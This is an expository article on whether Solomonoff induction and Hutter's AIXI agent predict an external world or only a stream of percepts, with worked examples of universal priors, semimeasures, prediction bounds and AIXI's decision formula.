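# Do Solomonoff induction and AIXI predict a world or only a stream of observations?

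## What the claim says and what is needed to judge it

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is an idealised method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. It considers every computer program that could have produced the symbols so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, is an idealised agent that uses the same kind of prediction to foresee the results of its actions, then picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. No real computer could run either of them exactly. Theorists use them as standards of perfect prediction and perfect agency, so it matters what the two predict.

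Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, models an observer as a robot with a video camera. A converter turns the camera's signal into 0s and 1s, and the robot's computer stores them in a file that grows for as long as the robot runs. Hutter suggests that in people, the signals in the optic and other sensory nerves could play the part of the file. In a simple case, the camera has a single pixel and points at a lamp that a timer switches on and off. Bright gives a 1 and dark gives a 0. The robot runs Solomonoff induction on the file and predicts that the next bit will probably be a 1. The question is whether that prediction is about the lamp or about the file.

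The robot's predictions are checked only against the next bit in the file, not against the lamp, but this doesn't settle whether the method predicts a world. Some writers conclude that the method is only about the file, and that the lamp is at best a device for computing it. Others answer that the best way to predict the file is to model the lamp, the timer, the room and eventually physics, so the method ends up modelling the world anyway. In *Algorithmic idealism*, the physicist Markus Müller (2024) contrasts the questions "What will I see next?" and "What is really the case in the world?" Solomonoff induction answers the first, and people disagree about how much it also answers the second.

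### Programs and their lengths

A string is a row of 0s and 1s. A percept is one unit of input to the reasoner. For the robot, a percept is one bit. For AIXI, it is an observation together with a reward, which is a number whose total AIXI tries to maximize. The percept stream is the whole sequence of percepts, written as one string.

A program is a finite list of instructions for a computer. Computers store instructions as bits, so a program is also a string, and its length is the number of bits in it. A program can be much shorter than what it prints. In *Law without law*, Müller (2019) compares a million zeros, the first million binary digits of π, and the results of a thousand coin tosses. A short program prints the zeros, and a somewhat longer one prints the digits of π. For the coin tosses, probably no program is much shorter than one that contains all thousand bits and prints them.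 Measured by the length of the shortest program that prints each string, the coin tosses are the most complex of the three, although they are by far the shortest string.

Program length means nothing until somebody says which machine reads the program. The standard choice is a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, a device with a fixed and finite set of rules that reads and writes symbols on tapes, one cell at a time. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can imitate all the others. If $T$ is any other machine and $p$ is a program for it, then the universal machine $U$ satisfies

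$$U(x_T\,p) = T(p),$$

where $x_T$ is a string that depends on $T$ but not on $p$. Put $x_T$ in front of the program and $U$ prints what $T$ would have printed. Moving from $T$ to $U$ therefore never costs more than a fixed number of extra bits, however long the program is.

That fixed number of extra bits mostly doesn't matter for very long strings, but it can be decisive for the robot's first ten bits. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg points out in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that, for any particular string, two machines can be chosen so that its complexities on them differ by any amount. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that different universal machines therefore lead to different probabilities and different forecasts, though these converge, in a certain precise sense, as data accumulate. Sterkenburg notes that for any two such predictors there are still sequences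 on which they never agree. So anyone who argues that physics has a short program, or that some strange rival to physics has a shorter one, is relying on a choice of machine and ought to check that the argument holds for a different choice.

### Priors and updating

A prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any data come in. Solomonoff induction bases its prior on program length, giving a program of $n$ bits the weight $2^{-n}$. This is the chance of producing that particular program by tossing a fair coin once for each bit, so each extra bit halves the weight.

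Bayesian updating revises the weights as percepts arrive. Every hypothesis gives the next percept some probability. When the percept comes, the reasoner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability which that hypothesis gave to what actually happened, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

$$w_{\text{new}}(i) = \frac{w_{\text{old}}(i)\; p_i(x)}{Z}.$$

Here $x$ is the percept, $p_i(x)$ is the probability that hypothesis $i$ gave it, and $Z$ is the sum of all the numerators. The reasoner forecasts the next percept by averaging the hypotheses' probabilities, using the current weights.

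Suppose the robot has only three hypotheses about its one-pixel camera, with programs 3, 4 and 5 bits long. On any ordinary machine the programs would be longer, but the arithmetic would be the same. The prior weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, which rescale to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The robot then receives a 1, followed by a 0.

| Hypothesis | Length | Prior | After "1" | After "1, 0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
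| Every bit is 1 | 3 bits | 4/7 | 8/13 | 0 |
| Bits alternate: 1, 0, 1, 0 … | 4 bits | 2/7 | 4/13 | 8/9 |
| Every bit is a fair coin toss | 5 bits | 1/7 | 1/13 | 1/9 |

The simplest hypothesis gains a little probability from the 1 and is ruled out by the 0. The coin hypothesis is consistent with any data, but it gives each bit a probability of only one half, so it falls behind any rule that predicts the bits correctly. The robot's probability that the third bit will be a 1 is 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18, or about 94%. The full method does this with all programs at once.

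That calculation used only program lengths and probabilities of bits. It included nothing about the lamp, but it also didn't depend on how a program produces its bits. A program could print 1, 0, 1, 0 by flipping a single stored digit, or by simulating a timer, a filament and the light crossing the room. The updating rule weights these two programs differently only if their lengths differ.

### Four readings of the claim

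A phenomenalist reasoner's hypotheses are about its own percepts, while a physicalist reasoner's hypotheses are about a world that contains the reasoner as one physical thing among others. The AI theorist Vanessa Kosoy made nearly the same distinction in an interview, *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022). She said that an agent in the usual framework has to phrase its hypotheses from its own subjective point of view, whereas she wants hypotheses that describe the universe from a "bird's eye view".

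People mean several things when they say that Solomonoff induction predicts only a stream of observations, not just that it is a phenomenalist reasoner, and they shift from one meaning to another. For example, in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue arguing against Solomonoff induction as a foundation for AI, Rob Bensinger objects that an inductor modelled on AIXI "treats its perceptual stream as its universe" and takes an interest in the external world only as "a theoretical construct for predicting observations". His objection combines claims about what the inductor takes to exist, what its hypotheses are for, and what it cares about. Any one of these claims could be true of an agent without the others.

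On the mildest reading, the claim is that only percepts can confirm or refute a hypothesis. This is true of Solomonoff induction by construction, because the weights change only through $p_i(x)$, and $x$ is always a percept. It is hard to see how any reasoner could do otherwise. If somebody smashes a lamp in the next room, the robot cannot take account of it until some bit in the file comes out differently. Kosoy, whose own theory is physicalist, told Filan that the evidence an agent actually has is the evidence of its senses. Agents of the kind she describes know their own source code, and their hypotheses describe universes rather than percepts. Such an agent searches a hypothetical universe for places where its code is running and looks up what inputs the code receives there. It expects to perceive those inputs if the hypothesis is right, so its actual percepts count for or against that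 universe.

A stronger reading, about hypotheses, holds that two hypotheses count as one if they give all percepts the same probabilities. If a second lamp is put behind the robot, where its light never reaches the pixel, and the robot is bolted to the floor so that it can never turn round, then "one lamp" and "two lamps" give every possible file the same probability. A physicalist robot can still treat them as different hypotheses. It might give "one lamp" four times the weight of "two lamps", and since $p_i(x)$ is always equal for the two, the ratio will always stay at four to one. That robot satisfies the evidence reading but violates the hypotheses reading.

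Whether Solomonoff induction satisfies the hypotheses reading depends on what counts as a hypothesis. If a hypothesis is a program, then a simulation with one lamp and a simulation with two are different hypotheses, each with its own weight, even though they print the same bits. If a hypothesis is an assignment of probabilities to strings of percepts, the two simulations are the same hypothesis, and the second lamp is a detail of how it is computed. Both conventions are reasonable. Sterkenburg presents a theorem that the two ways of writing Solomonoff's predictor, as a sum over programs and as a weighted average over probability assignments, yield exactly the same class of predictors, so no forecast could distinguish them. Much of the disagreement about worlds and streams is about whether differences inside a program should count if they never affect its output.

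The existence reading is the further claim that the reasoner takes its percepts to be all there is and gives no credence to anything beyond them. Suppose a robot merges percept-equivalent hypotheses, so that a single entry covers "one lamp", "two lamps" and "no lamp, just bits that come and go as though there were one". The robot has no opinion about which of these is true, which is different from denying that there is a lamp. To get from merging to denial, it would need an extra principle that the updating rule doesn't contain, perhaps that whatever makes no difference to percepts isn't real. One could object that a robot with no separate number for the lamp has, in effect, given the lamp no credence. In that weak sense it has, but then the existence reading only repeats the hypotheses reading, so it seems better to keep the name for outright denial.

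The last reading is about values and says that only percepts matter to the reasoner. It doesn't apply to Solomonoff induction alone, because a pure predictor has no goals. AIXI's goal is to collect reward, which is part of the percept, so the values reading fits AIXI by definition. But the values reading doesn't follow from the existence reading. A robot could be certain that only its percepts exist, yet have been given the goal of having as many lit lamps as possible. It would believe that the number of lit lamps is zero whatever it does, so the goal would never guide its actions, but the goal would still be about lamps.

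The opposite case probably matters more in practice. An agent can believe in lamps, atoms and galaxies but care only about its own input, much as a person might accept all of modern physics and want only pleasant experiences. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger objects that AIXI maximises a sensory reward channel instead of optimising the universe it lives in. This objection may well be right, but it is not evidence about what AIXI believes exists.

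### The words other writers use

Few people in this dispute use the term "phenomenalist". Bensinger mainly uses "Cartesianism", meaning a barrier, crossed only by sensory bits and action bits, between the inductor's own reasoning and the programs it hypothesises. He uses "solipsism" for the agent's preferences. The Cartesian charge is separate from all four readings, because an agent might believe in a rich physical world and still leave itself out of it. "Dualist agent" is a plainer name for roughly this kind of agent, one that models its own reasoning and choices as outside the world.

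Hutter calls a theory of the universe "subjective" when it also specifies where the observer is. Such a theory still includes the universe, and Hutter distinguishes the observer's experience from "the objectively existing universe or multiverse". In the same paper, he writes that a bit-string is the only observation and that all higher ontologies are "pure 'imagination'". The remark about imagination makes more sense as a provocative statement of the evidence reading than as a statement of the existence reading.

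A commenter in the forum thread *What does Solomonoff induction say about brain duplication* called Solomonoff induction "solipsistic phenomenal idealism", the view that only one's own experiences are fundamental and physical things are constructed from them.

Müller also uses "idealism" for a view about reality. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) defines realism as the view that we all inhabit an external physical world governed by laws of physics. Müller denies that such a world is fundamental and derives it from the momentary states of observers, which he takes to be abstract patterns and not necessarily mental. His position is the closest of these to the existence reading, but it keeps a derived physical world, while the existence reading has no world at all. The probabilities in his theory are also actual chances of what an observer will see next, which hold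 even for an insect too simple to have beliefs, whereas the existence reading is about what a reasoner believes.

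## Solomonoff's predictor and the monotone machine

The hypotheses reading depends on whether a hypothesis is a program or only the probabilities that the program gives to strings. Solomonoff's predictor has two standard definitions, one for each answer. The older one uses programs and needs a special kind of Turing machine.

### The three tapes

A monotone machine has an input tape, an output tape and a work tape. It reads its program from the input tape one bit at a time, from left to right, and can neither go back nor write on that tape. It writes on the output tape from left to right and never erases anything there. It can move in both directions on the work tape, writing and erasing as often as it needs to. A fixed, finite set of rules determines each step from the symbols on the input and work tapes. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) gives this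 definition, and *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2003) describes the same three tapes.

The machine is called "monotone" because its output can only grow. Once it has printed 0110, its output will begin with 0110 whatever it reads next. The robot's file grows in the same way, so the two are easy to compare. A program remains a candidate as long as its output begins with the file. If a program simulates a lamp and a timer, it does so on the work tape, which is not compared with the file.

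A universal monotone machine is too complicated to follow by hand, but a toy machine with three rules shows how the definition works.

| If the input begins with | the machine |
|---|---|
| 0 | prints 0, 1, 0, 1 … for ever |
| 10 | copies the rest of the input to the output |
| 11 | prints a single 0 and nothing after it |

Suppose somebody fills the input tape by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The output begins with 0 if the input begins with 0 (probability 1/2), with 100 (1/8) or with 11 (1/4), so the total probability is 7/8. The universal prior $M$ is the same kind of probability, worked out for a universal monotone machine $U$:

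$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program $p$, and $U(p)=x*$ means that the output begins with $x$. The sum covers only minimal programs, those that would no longer print $x$ without their last bit. Without this restriction, the sum would count the same coin tosses many times. On the toy machine, the inputs 00, 01 and 000 all produce 0101…, but the one-bit program 0 already accounts for them.

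Short programs get more weight in this sum, even though nobody has assumed that the world is simple. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain why. Suppose all $2^L$ programs of some great length $L$ are equally probable. A program of $n$ bits is the beginning of $2^{L-n}$ of them, and the extra bits are only padding, so its share is $2^{-n}$. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a fundamental justification for Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, denies that arguments of this type can justify the razor, and argues that the method instead assumes "effectiveness", or roughly computability. The criticism seems fair, since the padding argument already assumes that a program produces the data.

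### Why the probabilities fall short of one

On the toy machine, the output begins with 00 with probability 1/16, because of the program 1000, and with 01 with probability 9/16, because of the programs 0 and 1001. These add up to 10/16, but the output begins with 0 with probability 14/16. The other 4/16 comes from the program 11, which prints 0 and then nothing more.

A semimeasure is an assignment of probabilities that allows for such gaps. It gives the empty string a probability of at most one, and for every string $x$ it satisfies

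$$\nu(x0) + \nu(x1) \le \nu(x).$$

$M$ is a semimeasure for the same reason as the toy. Hutter (2005) explains in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* that some programs print $x$ and stop, while others run forever without printing anything more. We can't exclude these programs in advance, because no general method can tell whether a program that has stopped printing will print again. Wood and colleagues prove that some probability is lost after every string. For any program that prints $x$ and then continues, there is a slightly longer program that runs the original but stops after printing as many bits as $x$ has.

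Solomonoff's remedy was to rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1. After a first 0, the toy machine gives 1 a probability of 9/14 and 0 a probability of 1/14, and rescaling turns these into 9/10 and 1/10. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* describes the alternative of leaving $M$ alone and treating the remaining 4/14 as the probability that the string ends there. Some writers go further and interpret it as the reasoner's chance of dying.

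### What Solomonoff proposed and what Levin proved

Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) proposed four models of induction, all of which extend a long sequence of symbols. In one, the prior probability of a sequence depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. Solomonoff thought the first model was probably equivalent to the other three, and admitted that the paper had few rigorous results. Another model, as Sterkenburg recounts, was a weighted average of all computable probability assignments, and Solomonoff noted that this average was not itself computable.

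Leonid Levin supplied the rigour in his 1971 dissertation, since published in English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin, 2010). Levin defined a "process" as a computable rule that turns strings into strings, such that lengthening the input never changes the output already given. A process is thus a monotone machine described without tapes. Levin proved that the probabilities produced by giving a process random input are exactly those that a program can approximate from below. Such a program prints fractions that never decrease and get arbitrarily close to the true value, but nobody can tell from the fractions how close they have come. These probabilities are usually called "lower semicomputable". One can approximate $M(x)$, for example, by running all programs side by side and adding $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to the total whenever another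 minimal program $p$ has printed $x$.

Levin's main result for prediction was that this class has a universal member. For every $\nu$ in the class there is a constant $c > 0$ such that the universal member gives every string $x$ a probability of at least $c\,\nu(x)$. Levin also remarked that the computable measures, whose probabilities do add up, have no such member. The theory therefore allows silent programs and missing probability because a universal predictor isn't available without them.

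### The mixture, and what it leaves out

The other definition of the predictor doesn't mention programs. It takes a list $\nu_1, \nu_2, \dots$ of all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, gives each a positive weight $w_i$ so that the weights total at most one, and averages:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x).$$

The toy machine can be written in this form. Its output is the alternating sequence with weight 1/2, a series of fair coin tosses with weight 1/4 (because copying random input gives random output), and a lone 0 with weight 1/4. The probability that the output begins with 01 is then 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 0 = 9/16, as before.

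Wood and colleagues show that the same regrouping works for any universal machine. Each program that produces output on $U$ consists of a header $h_i$, which picks out some monotone machine $T_i$, followed by a program $p$ for that machine. The lengths add, so the weights multiply, and the header's weight comes out of the inner sum:

$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(h_i)} \sum_{p\,:\,T_i(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)} = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(h_i)}\,\lambda_i(x).$$

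Here $\lambda_i(x)$ is the probability that $T_i$, with random input, prints something beginning with $x$. By Levin's theorem these $\lambda_i$ are all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, apart from a technicality about the empty string, so $M$ is a mixture of them. Two mixtures with different weights generally give a string different probabilities, but the ratio between these probabilities stays within fixed limits for all strings, which is what people mean by saying that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor. Wood and colleagues also prove the converse, that every mixture of this kind is exactly the $M$ of some universal machine.

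The middle expression refers to programs, but the right-hand one contains only weights and the probabilities of strings. It leaves out whatever $T_i$ computes on its work tape. If two machines have the same probability of printing each string, their weights add together.

One program keeps a three-bit counter on its work tape. At each step it prints the counter's lowest bit and adds one, returning to zero after seven. Another program prints 01 over and over.

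| Counter | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that prints the lowest bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Program that repeats 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Program that prints 1 only at seven | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The lowest-bit program and the repeating program have identical outputs, so no data can separate them. If the repeating program is 12 bits long and the lowest-bit program is 20, the repeating program has 256 times the weight, and this ratio never changes because both programs give every bit of 0101… a probability of one. If each program counts as a hypothesis, the odds are 256 to 1 against a counter, but that figure depends entirely on the choice of universal machine. A machine with a built-in counter might reverse the odds. The mixture has one entry for the alternating sequence, and both programs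 contribute to its weight.

If the counter instead prints 1 only at seven, the output is seven 0s and a 1, repeated. After a 0, the next bit may be 0 or 1, depending on how many 0s have come since the last 1. The cycle has eight positions, each with a different future, so any program that prints this sequence has to distinguish all eight. That takes at least three bits of memory, on the work tape or in the machine's internal state. The counter's two upper bits, which made no difference to the alternating sequence, now affect the output, and the mixture has to reflect them.

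The mixture represents a world only in a limited sense. A ring of eight cells with a token that moves round one cell at a time would give the same output as the counter, and so would an eight-line script. The mixture has one entry for all three. That entry specifies eight situations and their order, but not what kind of thing goes through them.

The predictions can still look very much like belief in a counter. Suppose the program reads three more bits from its random input and uses them as the starting number. After $k$ zeros and no 1, with $k$ at most seven, $8-k$ starting numbers remain possible, and the probability that the next bit is a 1 is $1/(8-k)$. This probability starts at 1/8, rises to 1/4 after four zeros, and reaches 1 after seven. A person who believed in the counter and was working out its position would give exactly these forecasts, but so would a person who had memorised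 the eight fractions and had never heard of counters.

The mixture merges two hypotheses only if they give the same probability to every finite string, so a difference in hidden state can separate them even if it won't affect observations for years. The robot with a second lamp behind it could never turn round, so "one lamp" and "two lamps" were the same hypothesis. If the bolts holding it to the floor will rust through in ten years, and it can then turn, the two hypotheses give different probabilities to sufficiently long files. They are separate entries from the first day, even though ten years of data will not favour either.

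Rathmanner and Hutter discuss a case where this matters, the hypothesis that all ravens are black. What they call the physical hypothesis is that the proportion of non-black ravens in the population is zero. The observational hypothesis is that no non-black raven will ever appear in the data. They treat the two as equivalent, which is correct, leaving aside events of probability zero, if each observation is an independent random draw from the population. But suppose that some white ravens live on an island from which no observation will ever come. Then the observational hypothesis is true even though the physical one is false. The mixture can represent only the observational hypothesis, because it contains only probabilities of data.

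The list of entries is not unique either. In the toy example, we could replace the fair-coin entry of weight 1/4 with two entries of weight 1/8, one for "0 and then coin tosses" and one for "1 and then coin tosses", and every string would keep its probability. So even someone with a complete record of the predictor's forecasts could not tell which hypotheses went into it. This favours the hypotheses reading, but it is also a reason not to treat any one list as the predictor's real beliefs.

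### What the predictor guarantees

Every term in the mixture is positive or zero, so leaving out all but one of them can only make the total smaller:

$$\xi(x) \ge w_i\,\nu_i(x) \quad \text{for every string } x.$$

This is dominance, and the guarantees about prediction follow from it. To measure how well a predictor does, charge it $-\log_2 q$ bits whenever it gave probability $q$ to the bit that actually came. A correct forecast made with certainty costs nothing, and a forecast of one half costs one bit. The probabilities of successive bits multiply to give the probability of the whole string, so the total charge on $x$ is $-\log_2 \nu_i(x)$ for $\nu_i$ and $-\log_2 \xi(x)$ for the mixture. The difference between them is the mixture's regret, and dominance limits it:

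$$-\log_2 \xi(x) + \log_2 \nu_i(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 w_i.$$

On the toy machine the alternating sequence has weight 1/2, so the regret against it can never exceed one bit. If the data are 0101…, the toy machine gives the first three bits probabilities of 7/8, 9/14 and 17/18. Their product is 17/32, and it falls towards 1/2 as the sequence continues, without reaching it. Almost all the regret comes from the first two bits.

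If a 1,000-bit program prints the stream, $M$ assigns every beginning of the stream a probability of at least $2^{-1000}$, so its total log loss is at most 1,000 bits. Each time $M$ assigns the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, its log loss grows by at least one bit, so this can happen at most 1,000 times, even if the robot runs forever.

The more familiar bounds concern squared error. For a stream $x_1x_2\ldots$ whose shortest program has $n$ bits, Hutter derives

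$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-M(x_t\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2 \;\le\; -\tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\ln M(x_t\mid x_{<t}) \;\le\; \tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,n,$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before the $t$-th. The first step uses the fact that $(1-a)^2$ is never more than $-\tfrac12 \ln a$ for $a$ between 0 and 1. The second adds up the logarithms and uses $M \ge 2^{-n}$. Since the infinite sum is finite, the probability of the correct next bit must approach one.

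Solomonoff proved the corresponding result for random sources in 1978. If a computable measure $\mu$ generates the bits, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\Bigl[\bigl(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\Bigr] \;\le\; \tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu) + c.$$

$\mathbb{E}_\mu$ is the average over the streams that $\mu$ might produce, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\mu$, and $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $\mu$. If $K(\mu)$ is 1,000 bits, the main term is about 347. Ignoring $c$, there will be fewer than 35,000 occasions on average in the infinite stream when $M$'s probability differs from the true one by more than 0.1. The bound doesn't limit how late those occasions come.

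These are strong guarantees about prediction, but they have little to do with simplicity. The regret bound requires only that $\nu_i$ have positive weight, and the length of its description affects only how large the permitted regret is. Sterkenburg similarly argues that dominance explains the predictor's success and that Occam's razor adds nothing clear to the explanation. He also notes that other continuous, computable random sources can replace the fair coin, with suitable machines, and yield the same class of predictors, although the weights are then no longer $2^{-\ell(p)}$.

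The bounds also don't guarantee a true account of the source. They are stated in terms of $\mu$, a probability assignment, which is the same for the lowest-bit program and the repeating program. $M$'s forecasts will be equally excellent whether or not a counter really generates the stream. Even among different probability assignments, good forecasts don't show that the weight has settled on the right one. "0101 for ever" and "0101 up to the trillionth bit and then only 0s" agree on the first trillion bits, so no observation before then can change the ratio of their weights. Rathmanner and Hutter take the view that, for purely practical purposes, only the predictions matter and not the models.

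### The mixture as a pool of forecasters

So far each $\nu_i$ has been a hypothesis about where the data come from. In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg develops another interpretation, in which the $\nu_i$ are competing predictors. Each $\nu_i$ forecasts the next bit from the earlier ones, giving a 1 after $x$ the probability $\nu_i(x1)/\nu_i(x)$. The mixture averages these forecasts and adjusts the predictors' weights by the same arithmetic as Bayesian updating, but a weight is now a predictor's influence on the average, not the probability that a hypothesis is true.

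The interpretation is attractive because it assumes less about the source. The error bound for random sources holds only if $\mu$ is computable, and natural sources may not be. People who make forecasts have to compute them, so it seems reasonable to compare a predictor only with computable rivals. The regret bound against those rivals applies to every stream, whatever produced it. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, calls the two aims universal reliability (predicting well whatever the source is) and universal optimality (predicting not much worse than any other method on any data).

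The pool interpretation does seem to strengthen the hypotheses reading. If two methods give the same forecasts after every possible past, it is natural to count them as one method, and the lowest-bit program and the repeating program then no longer count as different. But the interpretation removes hypotheses about percepts as well as hypotheses about lamps, because a method for forecasting bits is not a claim that the stream will go 0101…. If the entries are methods, their weights aren't degrees of belief, and the predictor holds neither the phenomenalist's beliefs nor the physicalist's.

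The pool interpretation also leaves open how the methods arrive at their forecasts. A meteorologist might predict rain by modelling the atmosphere, and an employer who checks only whether it rained would be wrong to conclude that the model was only about rain. Whether the most heavily weighted methods would similarly model physics depends on which programs are short, which the interpretation does not specify.

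The argument for optimality also has a serious flaw, which Sterkenburg shows with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a stream by computing its forecast at each step and choosing a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The stream is computable, so another computable predictor gets every bit right. The first predictor incurs a loss of at least one bit at every step, so its regret against the second grows without limit. A pool of all computable predictors has bounded regret against each of them, so it can't be computable and doesn't belong to the class that was meant to contain every possible method.

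Moving to lower semicomputable semimeasures solves only part of the problem. $M$ belongs to its own class as an assignment of probabilities to strings, but its forecasts are ratios of those probabilities, and Sterkenburg proves that the ratios are not lower semicomputable. He concludes that there can be no universal prediction method, which weakens the main reason for preferring the pool interpretation. If the entries are instead hypotheses about the source, using $M$ amounts to assuming that some lower semicomputable semimeasure generates the data. Sterkenburg thinks a computable measure seems a more natural assumption, but he suggests that assuming a semimeasure is perhaps best understood as assuming that a monotone machine with random input produces the data. Such a machine has a work tape, so on this interpretation the source includes more than the stream, even if we can't determine from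 the data what is on the tape.

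## AIXI and chronological environments

Solomonoff's predictor receives observations but takes no actions. Suppose the robot now has a switch with two positions, 0 and 1, and doesn't know whether the switch controls the lamp or the old timer still does. To choose a position, the robot needs a forecast of light or dark for each one. AIXI gets such forecasts from hypotheses that take its actions as an input.

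### The cycle

AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle $t$, AIXI chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, made up of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. This continues for a lifetime of $m$ cycles. Most rewards may be zero. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) suggests giving a chess player +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

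In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models an agent and its environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a work tape that the other can't read. The two machines have symmetrical roles until Hutter adds reward. He breaks the symmetry because he expects that people will eventually be the environment and will want to dictate what counts as good.

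### Environments that can't look ahead

A chronological machine may read actions only up to $a_t$ before it prints $e_t$. This excludes a program that lights the lamp today if and only if the robot sets the switch to 1 tomorrow. The machine may use past actions in any way, so the switch could work only on every third attempt, or only after a hundred attempts.

A chronological environment is the rule of probabilities that such a machine produces. It gives a number $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$, the probability that the percepts are $e_1$ to $e_t$ when the agent's actions are $a_1$ to $a_t$. As with ordinary semimeasures, some probability may go missing at each step, so that for every possible next action $a_{t+1}$

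$$\sum_{e_{t+1}} \nu(e_{1:t+1}\,\|\,a_{1:t+1}) \;\le\; \nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

The double bar has a different meaning from the single bar in a conditional probability. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI* that $\nu$ is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts. The simplest example comes from Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Each action in their environment is 0 or 1, and the percept consists only of a reward equal to the action. For the first cycle, $\nu(1\,\|\,1)$ and $\nu(0\,\|\,0)$ are both 1, while $\nu(1\,\|\,0)$ and $\nu(0\,\|\,1)$ are both 0. These four numbers add up to 2, so they can't be the probabilities of the four possible action-percept pairs. They are two separate forecasts, one for each action, and they contain no information about which action the agent will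 take.

AIXI's mixture averages over all lower semicomputable chronological environments, much as Solomonoff's does over semimeasures:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \;\stackrel{\times}{=} \sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:t})=e_{1:t}} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The sign $\stackrel{\times}{=}$ means equality up to a constant factor, and $U$ is now a universal chronological machine, which reads both a program $p$ and the actions.

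### The decision formula

With $k$ for the current cycle, AIXI's action is

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \bigl[r_k + \dots + r_m\bigr] \sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that turn the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ into the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. The first $k-1$ actions and percepts have already happened, so the sum excludes any program that would have printed different percepts. The rest of the sequence is one possible future. Random environments need no separate term, because Hutter treats them as mixtures of deterministic programs.

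The square bracket is the total reward in that future. This is the term that makes the values reading true of standard AIXI.

The sums over $o$ and $r$ average over percepts, which AIXI doesn't control, and each "max" picks the best action. The sums and maxes alternate because AIXI will already have seen the percept of cycle $k$ when it chooses $a_{k+1}$. If all the maximizing came first, AIXI would have to commit to a complete list of actions in advance. "Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum. The formula leaves out the usual division by the total weight of the surviving programs because the divisor is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which is best.

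### Three cycles with a switch

Suppose the robot lives for three cycles and each percept is a single bit, which is also the reward. The lamp in fact copies the switch. The robot considers only three programs, whose lengths are again far too short to be realistic. It sets the switch to 1 twice and gets a 1 each time.

| Program | Length | Prior | After the first cycle | After the second cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
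| Timer: 1, 0, 1 whatever the robot does | 4 bits | 4/7 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Copy: the percept equals the action | 5 bits | 2/7 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Reversed: the percept is the opposite of the action | 6 bits | 1/7 | 0 | 0 |

Before each cycle the robot has two forecasts.

| Probability that the next percept is 1 | First cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| if the action is 1 | 6/7 | 1/3 | 1 |
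| if the action is 0 | 5/7 | 0 | 0 |

In the first cycle, the timer and copy programs both print 1 if the robot chooses 1, so the probability of a percept of 1 is 4/7 + 2/7 = 6/7. If it chooses 0, the timer and the reversed switch print 1, so the probability is 4/7 + 1/7 = 5/7. The robot chooses 1 and gets a 1, which eliminates the reversed switch. In the second cycle, the timer prints 0 and the copy program repeats the action, so choosing 1 will separate them. The percept is 1 again, which leaves only the copy program. If the robot had chosen 0 in the second cycle, both programs would have printed 0 and it would have learned nothing.

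The decision formula recommends these two actions. If the robot starts with 1, then with probability 6/7 it gets a reward of 1. Its best second action is then 1, which pays 1/3 on average, and it can be sure of a reward in the third cycle whichever program is right. With probability 1/7 it gets nothing at first, but it now knows that the switch is reversed and can collect 2 by choosing 0 twice. The expected total is

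$$\tfrac67\left(1+\tfrac13+1\right)+\tfrac17\cdot 2=\tfrac{16}{7}.$$

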